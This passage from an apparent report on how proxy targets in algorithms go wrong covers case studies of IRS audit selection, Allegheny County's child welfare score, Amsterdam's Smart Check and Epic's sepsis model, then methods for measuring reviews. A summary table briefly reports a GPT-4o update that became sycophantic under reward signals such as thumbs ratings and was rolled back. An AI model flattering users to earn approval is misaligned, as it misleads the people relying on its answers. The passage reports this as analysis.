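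Mahamadou and colleagues treat this as a problem for particular groups, including patients on blood thinners. Excluding those patients from the hospital's alerts would be a quick and sensible precaution. But for other patients, "stable" would still not mean the same as "not worth testing", and a better target might account for how likely a result is to change treatment.

SendOff is meant to find the patients who would benefit most from help with the move home, but it predicts who will return to the hospital. A patient who returns after misreading an English medication label might have needed only an interpreter. Another patient may have an equally high risk that no amount of help would reduce.

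The reviewers found these problems without asking directly about the target, because they asked people who understood the work. The developers had already trained HeartRead and SendOff before the interviews. Tracing the label with the same clinicians before training would probably have brought up the bleeding patient sooner. The study is about which groups people named, so it isn't evidence that the reviews changed any tool.

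A FURM review can at least take place before a hospital commits to a tool. *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan et al., 2024), which introduced the process, reported on six tools, two of which had moved on to planning and implementation. The other four did not necessarily fail because of their targets, since the reviews also considered cost and usefulness.

### Asking who defined the problem

Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that audits begin with the purpose of a system. They warn that an audit that starts after an organization has chosen its objective "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They want auditors to find out:

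- who selected the objective and which alternatives they considered
- why they chose an AI system, and what would happen without automation
- which proxies the system uses, and why these represent the underlying goal

Other questions are who controls the system, who benefits from it, who bears its errors, and who can contest its decisions. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add all these questions to existing assessments instead of creating a new agency. Parts of their proposal already exist in voluntary form. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework includes a decision on whether to go ahead with a system, and UNESCO's ethical assessment covers whether using AI is justified.

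Their main example is Impact Pro, but they overstate what a better target would have achieved. They treat 46.5%, a figure from the audit's simulation, as the share of places Black patients would have received. The model that Obermeyer and colleagues actually trained on chronic conditions reached 26.7%. That is still far above the cost model's 14.1%, and it is enough to support the proposal.

Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors shouldn't decide public policy, but reply that the objective of an AI system is already a policy choice and that an audit only makes it visible. Auditors can leave it to the people who run a care program to decide whether it should help the sickest patients or save money, but can still ask for evidence that cost is a good measure of sickness, because that is a factual question.

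Cost is a practical concern. Ragnedda and Ruiu would reserve the full test for systems with serious effects on people's work, health, credit or public services, and would use standard templates to help smaller organizations. Naming the target and the alternatives costs little if the team kept a target record. Checking whether the answers are true costs more, because someone may have to interview or examine a few hundred people. A small public agency could share this expense with others that buy the same product, though it would need to check that the proxy works similarly among its own clients.

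Trade secrecy is a weak reason for hiding most targets. "Total medical spending next year" reveals nothing about a model's features or parameters, and Impact Pro's competitors were predicting cost too. The argument is stronger for language models, whose developers may have spent a lot of money on thousands of automatic graders. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest a confidential annex for regulators and a public summary for everyone else, and the AI Office's access to documents under Annex XI already works somewhat like such an annex. Buyers do best to settle access before signing a contract. Canada's Secretariat advises departments to consider early whether trade secrets will limit their ability to examine and test a product.

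Assessors' dependence on developers is harder to solve. New York's law bars auditors with a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, but the employer can still choose and pay the auditor. Under Article 27, a public body has to judge harms partly from information the developer provides. Ragnedda and Ruiu want regulators to approve auditors, set minimum standards and require disclosure of financial ties.

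Those rules would make auditors more trustworthy, but even an honest auditor can't find a bad target from the developer's documents if the developer never looked for the fault. An independent auditor also needs data such as the diagnoses and laboratory results used in the Obermeyer audit. A hospital that buys a scoring tool could use the contract to secure its physicians' right to compare the vendor's target with their patients' records before it agrees to use the tool.

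## What reviews of deployed systems found about their targets

Reviewers have examined the targets of a few systems after launch in enough detail to compare them, including the US tax agency's method of choosing whom to audit, a child welfare score in Pennsylvania, a check on welfare applications in Amsterdam and a commercial warning score for sepsis. For each of these four, this section describes what the system predicted, what people wanted from it, what else it could have predicted, what its makers wrote down beforehand, who found a fault, how long that took and what changed.

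### Tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about half a percent of individual tax returns. In recent years, roughly 40% or more of these audits have involved people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers with low or moderate incomes. An automated program, the Dependent Database, selected about three quarters of the audited EITC returns for 2014.

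*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, even though it doesn't collect data on race. Among Earned Income Tax Credit claimants, the ratio was 2.9 to 4.4.

These figures are ranges because the researchers had to estimate race. They used each taxpayer's name and neighborhood to calculate b, the probability that the person is Black, and then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. One method weights each taxpayer by b. It underestimates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other people with the same b. The other fits a line that predicts audits from b and takes the line's slope as the gap. It overestimates the gap if, among people of the same race, those with a higher b face more audits. Both conditions held in North Carolina,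 where voter records showed the race of about 2.5 million taxpayers, so the true gap probably lies between the two estimates. Other organizations that lack data on race could check their targets in the same way.

According to public documents, the program's purpose is to find people who claim refundable credits they don't qualify for. (A refundable credit is one that the government pays out even to people who owe no tax.) The main alternative is to look for the largest amount of unreported tax from any source. Elzayn and colleagues compared the two targets using returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had picked at random and checked almost line by line. Because the true errors on these returns were known, the researchers could carry out the Oracle Test, otherwise a thought experiment, by ranking people as a perfect model of each target would. They also trained ordinary models to predict each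 target. Every method in the table selects 1.45% of EITC claimants for audit, which matches the actual audit rate.

| How the returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average unreported tax per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | — |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
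| Predicted total unreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total unreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Changing the target from credit overclaims to total unreported tax reverses the racial gap in who is selected for audit. The people with the most unreported tax are disproportionately not Black, and they typically run a business and hide so much of its income that they appear to qualify for the credit. A model of overclaims gives them low priority because an overclaim can't be larger than the credit. It gives higher priority to people who claimed a child they weren't entitled to claim. This error appears on 80% of the returns that a perfect model of overclaims selects and 33% of those that the trained model selects. When the target is total unreported tax, the figures are 27% and 4%. Across all EITC claimants, the random audits found the error on about 27% of Black claimants'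 returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. One likely reason for the difference is that people can't claim an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child.

The target explains only part of the gap. If the model predicted credit overclaims perfectly, the audit rates would still differ by 1.08 percentage points, compared with the actual 1.96. Prediction errors probably account for some of the rest. For example, the birth records that the IRS uses to check family relationships are more likely to lack the father's details when the taxpayer is Black. Journal of Accountancy's *Research finds algorithms, unscrupulous preparers behind audit bias* describes another cause found by IRS researchers. Weekly quotas led the agency to go too far down its ranked list in some weeks, which seems to have added to the bias until better scheduling largely solved the problem.

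The main practical objection to changing the target is cost. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The new target would raise the share of such returns among audited EITC returns from 3% to 93%, making the average audit about ten times as expensive. Thomas Hertz, an IRS economist and coauthor of the study, also warned that its revenue estimates assume full audits of about 18 hours. Thomson Reuters' *How the Tax World Has Responded to Stanford's Study* reports that most EITC audits are done by mail and take about an hour and a half.

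Hertz's warning is a good reason not to expect the simulated revenue in practice. However, the 2024 version of the study found that the extra tax detected would exceed the extra cost, and reached a similar conclusion when it based costs on the longer audits. The IRS would probably have to conduct fewer EITC audits at first, because only a limited number of its examiners can check business income.

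Whether credit overclaims were the wrong target depends on what the IRS wanted. Its managers say they aim to select people solely by their risk of noncompliance, which also includes hiding business income. But the government estimates that about a quarter of EITC spending is improper, and the high audit rate dates back to a 1997 political deal that preserved the credit's funding in return for stricter enforcement. Congress doesn't require the IRS to prioritize overclaims over other errors, so the agency can change this itself.

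### When silence counts as an error

*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, points to a problem with the labels as well. From 2009 until 2024, the IRS scored returns with a model that learned from past audits to predict "change" or "no change". If the IRS withholds a refund during an audit and the taxpayer never replies, the IRS records the result as a "change". Between 25% and 36% of the program's audits ended without a reply in fiscal years 2017 to 2022, and IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. A model trained on these records may partly learn to predict which taxpayers won't reply.

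IRS officials replied that past research did not suggest that many of the people who sent no documents qualified for the credit. They also estimated that the practice overstates noncompliance about equally for Black taxpayers and others. This is hard to verify without the documents.

A yes-or-no label also gives a $50 error and a $5,000 error the same value. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) notes that IRS models have historically predicted whether a taxpayer misreports. Predicting dollar amounts instead changes how audits are distributed across income levels, but Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that this choice caused the racial gap.

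The IRS could show GAO little written reasoning for its system. Its documentation on the validity of the selection rules dated from 2001 and did not justify the original choice of rules. Staff reviewed the program every year, but they judged it mainly by the share of audits that ended in no change, a figure that looks better when letters go unanswered.

The Dependent Database had been in use for about 22 years when the study by Elzayn and colleagues first appeared in January 2023. Two 2019 articles had already described geographic disparities in audits, and in 2021 the Treasury's inspector general found disproportionately many EITC audits in five southern states. None of these reports tested whether the choice of target caused the disparities.

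### What the tax agency changed

In May 2023, IRS Commissioner Danny Werfel told the Senate that the agency was evaluating a change of target, "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims". That September, Werfel (2023) announced fewer mail audits of people claiming credits, a change to the risk score and two pilot projects. According to his *Prepared Remarks* (2023), the IRS had developed the new risk score between 2020 and 2022, so it was not a response to the study.

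The largest change was in the number of audits. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes, shows that the responsible division started 86,521 EITC audits in fiscal 2024, down from 183,607 the year before. One of the pilots is still meant to find people who don't qualify for credits, but it uses a different kind of model. The other selects returns by their business expenses, to explore the study's finding about larger amounts of unreported tax.

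If the IRS halved both rates in the first row of the table, the gap would shrink from 1.96 to 0.98 percentage points, but the selection would be no fairer, because Black claimants would still face 2.9 times the audit rate of others. The IRS therefore has to decide whether to reduce the gap or the ratio. TIGTA found in May 2025 that the agency had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. The IRS had agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, including one to calculate the no-change rate without unanswered letters, but GAO still listed all six as open when the IRS gave an update in January 2025.

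### Child welfare in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, the tool uses hundreds of data elements to produce a risk score that helps staff decide whether to investigate. Staff do not use the tool for this decision when a call alleges abuse or severe neglect, because the county must investigate those calls, according to the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*.

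Allegheny County wanted to identify children at risk of serious abuse or neglect. The first version of its tool predicted two stand-ins for this: whether a child would be placed in foster care, and whether a child whose case the county did not investigate would be reported again within two years. Hotline staff saw the highest score that any child in the call received on either outcome. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) illustrates this with an example of two children.

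| Child | Foster care score | New report score |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 12 | 15 |
| Younger | 7 | 11 |

The staff member would see a 15, which comes from the prediction of a new report. The county later concluded that new reports were less closely linked to serious abuse and neglect than it wanted. A child can be reported repeatedly for other reasons, such as a custody dispute between relatives. Taking the maximum of the predictions allowed the weaker target to determine the score.

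The county wrote down far more than most organizations do. It commissioned a methodology report from the tool's designers and an ethical analysis from two outside academics, and published both with its own response. *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017) records that the county considered assessing children at birth but chose to assess them when a call arrives. Few records mention this kind of choice about population and use. The published reports are dated April 2017, eight months after launch, but the county says the ethical review preceded the launch, and the review describes the tool in the future tense.

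The review did not prevent the problem with new reports. Version 2, which the county introduced in December 2018, dropped that outcome and predicted only removal from home. The county's later research summary, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), explains that the old target "lacked face validity", because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Face validity is the easiest kind of validity to check, and checking it requires no model. The county took about two years and four months to act on the problem, but did so openly and gave its reasons.

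Critics still dispute the remaining target, which is the removal of a child from the home. Officials and courts decide on removals, so the model predicts what they will do. If they have removed some children because of poverty, or overlooked children in wealthier homes, the model can learn the same pattern. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, audited the tool and treats such design choices as policy decisions.

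Allegheny County has a reasonable defense. Removal is at least a serious outcome, and it requires more evidence than a phone call. The score supplements the judgment of hotline staff, who previously decided without it. The county also cites outside reviews on its page about the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Dare and Gambrill found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches.

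Some of this evidence is little help in judging the target, because a tool can predict removals more accurately without being better at finding children in danger. The outside evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), has a similar limitation. It counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. The first measure is the agency's own decision, and the second is the outcome the county had just dropped, measured over a shorter period.

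Hospital records are better evidence, since the child welfare agency doesn't produce them. The tool's designers compared its scores with such records in a 2020 article in *JAMA Pediatrics* and found that children with the highest scores had many more hospital visits for injuries than children with low scores. This supports the claim that the tool detects real danger but doesn't prove it, because many injuries are accidents and poverty may raise the risk of both injury and removal.

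### Welfare applications in Amsterdam

Amsterdam developed an algorithm called Smart Check to help decide which social assistance applications needed a closer look. Officials wanted to prevent fraud while protecting applicants' rights. Smart Check used 15 data points and historical records to label each application "research-worthy" or "not research-worthy", and an employee then checked the result. The city described the tool in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms.

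The city took many of the precautions that experts recommend. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes how it asked the Participatieraad, a citizen council on work and income, for advice. The city tested the algorithm for bias, found some and revised the algorithm. It then ran a limited pilot on real applications from April to July 2023, having said beforehand that the results would determine whether it adopted the new method.

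Some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, reports that the city found the system neither fair nor effective. The journalists obtained several versions of the algorithm through a public records request, which let outsiders examine the project after the city had stopped it.

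The choice of target may have contributed to the failure. Whether an application required further investigation depends partly on what earlier staff found suspicious, and an honest applicant with a missing document may need an investigation too. If investigators were more suspicious of some groups, a bias test that relied on their decisions would treat that suspicion as correct. The city could instead have investigated a random sample of applications and recorded which ones contained a significant error. That would have been slower and burdened honest applicants, but it would have provided labels for people nobody suspected.

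None of this proves the target was at fault, because a model can also behave differently in a pilot if the applicants have changed or its training data were limited. The case is better evidence for running a pilot than for any conclusion about targets. The city learned within about four months that the system didn't work well enough, and its officials were willing to stop after spending a lot of time and money.

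### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt treatment can save lives. Epic, a leading supplier of medical record software to US hospitals, offers a model that warns staff about patients who may develop sepsis. Hospitals wanted a warning before staff had noticed the condition.

Epic developed the original model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The label depended on billing codes for sepsis and on when clinicians responded to the condition, so the model partly learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis. Its features included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect an infection. Epic could instead have defined the onset of sepsis by changes in the patient, such as abnormal laboratory results and failing organs.

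Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. They identified sepsis by official surveillance criteria, or by a diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ failure. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

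They also found that the model identified only 183 patients, or 7% of those with sepsis, whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time. A warning could have helped these patients most. In a 2024 study in *NEJM AI*, a Michigan team found that the model did no better than chance when they counted only predictions made before clinicians had begun to respond. A test that includes later predictions gives the model credit for detecting the clinicians' own suspicions.

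Epic objected that the 2021 study did not reflect the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Tuning the threshold can reduce false alarms or missed cases, but reducing one increases the other, and the AUC stays the same. Retraining the model on a hospital's own patients could help more.

Epic later changed the target. The news site STAT reported in 2022 that the revised model used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on antibiotic orders. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. Little independent evidence about the original model was public before 2021, although hospitals had been using it for at least two years.

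### How long the faults took to find

The table adds two cases from earlier sections, the hospital cost score and the GPT-4o update.

| System | Target | What people wanted | On record before launch | Who noticed a problem | Time after launch | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS audits | Credit overclaims | Tax noncompliance | Rules, without reasons for them | Academic and government researchers | About 22 years | Fewer audits, a new score and pilots |
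| Allegheny tool | New reports and foster care | Serious abuse or neglect | Methods and an ethical review | The county, for new reports; critics, for removal | About 2 years and 4 months, for new reports | The county dropped new reports |
| Smart Check | "Research-worthy" applications | Fraud prevention | Bias tests and advice from citizens | The city | Up to 4 months, in a pilot | The city stopped the project |
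| Epic sepsis model | Sepsis as clinicians treated and billed it | Sepsis that staff had not yet noticed | Little in public | Hospital researchers | At least 2 years | A new definition of onset |
| Hospital cost score | Total cost | Health need | No public record of alternatives | Academic researchers | At least 4 years | Work on a new label |
| GPT-4o update | Several rewards, including thumbs ratings | Helpful and honest answers | Tests, but none for sycophancy | Users and OpenAI staff | Within 3 days | A rollback and new release checks |

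The times are only a rough guide, partly because researchers publish a study well after they first notice a problem. Still, the contrast between GPT-4o and the older systems is too large for publication delays to explain. Anyone who used ChatGPT could see flattery in a single answer. A taxpayer who receives an audit letter can't see how often the IRS audits other people, and a patient who isn't offered a place in a care program may never learn that a score existed. Finding faults of this kind requires comparing many cases, including people the system did not select.

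### Targets that people recorded and accepted

In most of these cases, the developers knew what they were predicting. The IRS stated publicly that its program looked for ineligible claims. Allegheny County published its two outcomes, and Amsterdam put its label in a public register. The cost model was marketed as a predictor of cost. A rule that only required each organization to name its target would not have caught any of these problems, although it might have helped buyers and outside critics find them sooner.

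The missing information was usually the reasoning or a detail of the label. The IRS could not produce a justification for its original rules. Its labels also included many cases in which a letter went unanswered, which is not clear from the terms "change" and "no change". A hospital that knew only that it was buying a "sepsis" score could not tell that the label depended on clinicians' behavior. In such cases, a fuller record would take little effort and would give a reviewer something specific to question.

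When people had openly accepted a target, a reviewer needed evidence against it or the authority to overrule them. The evidence came from sources outside the proxy, such as random tax audits, hospital records and laboratory results. But evidence can't settle every dispute. The random audits show what happens when the IRS pursues credit overclaims, but not how much the government should care about improper payments compared with hidden business income. Elected officials can decide that more sensibly than data scientists can, as long as someone tells them there is a choice to make.

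### Why failures can't show how often reviews succeed

All six cases became public because a system reached real users or at least a pilot. When a reviewer rejects a target in a planning meeting, there is usually no system to investigate and nobody to complain. The abandoned celiac project is known only because a data scientist described it to researchers in an interview. A collection of postmortems therefore understates the effectiveness of reviews by an unknown amount.

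Counting cases doesn't help. Suppose, for example, that organizations propose 100 bad targets, and that reviews catch most of them in one scenario and few in another.

| | Effective reviews | Weak reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Bad targets caught before launch | 80 | 20 |
| Caught targets that become public | 2 | 2 |
| Bad targets that launch | 20 | 80 |
| Launched targets that become public failures | 10 | 10 |

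In both scenarios, the public sees ten failures and two successes, because the share of each kind of case that becomes public differs between them. Outsiders discover half of the launched faults when reviews are effective and one in eight when reviews are weak. Someone who sees only the 12 public cases therefore can't tell whether reviews catch 80% of bad targets or 20%.

The average time to discovery has the same weakness. It leaves out faults that nobody has found yet, so it may be much too short. The known cases also come disproportionately from systems that outsiders could study. Obermeyer and colleagues had patients' health records, and the team that studied tax audits included government economists. A private employer whose system had a similar fault might never let outsiders examine it.

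### Data that would show it

Measuring how well reviews work requires a list of every target that organizations propose, including those they reject. The list would give each target's date, the reviewers' decision and reasons, and whether the team changed the target in response. Organizations could submit these entries in confidence to a regulator or a research group, which would publish only totals. Teams would have to register each project before its review, since otherwise they could leave out the embarrassing ones.

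Someone would then need to check a random sample of the approved targets against a better measure, for example two years after launch, whether or not anyone had complained. Rejected targets need checking too, because a committee that rejects everything will catch every bad target but also block useful systems, and it would look excellent if judged only by its number of rejections. A hospital could test a rejected target on past records without using it for patients.

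Having two teams review the same proposals independently takes less work and still gives an estimate of how many bad targets were missed. Suppose both teams examine the same 200 proposals. Team A finds 12 bad targets, team B finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Team B found half of team A's 12, so if the teams work independently and every bad target is equally easy to find, team B probably found about half of them all. That implies a total of about 20. The teams found 16 between them, which leaves about 4 that both missed. The real number is probably higher, because some bad targets are more obvious than others and both teams will tend to find the obvious ones.

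Organizers could also plant proposals with known faults among the genuine ones and count how many faults the reviewers catch. The planted cases would have to be unfamiliar, because many reviewers now know about the use of health care cost as a stand-in for health need.

An experiment could test whether review improves targets by randomly assigning projects to a review before training or to the organization's usual process. If 20% of targets were bad under the usual process and review cut this to 10%, the experiment would need about 200 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few hospitals or city governments start that many projects, but a national health service or a large group of agencies could pool theirs.
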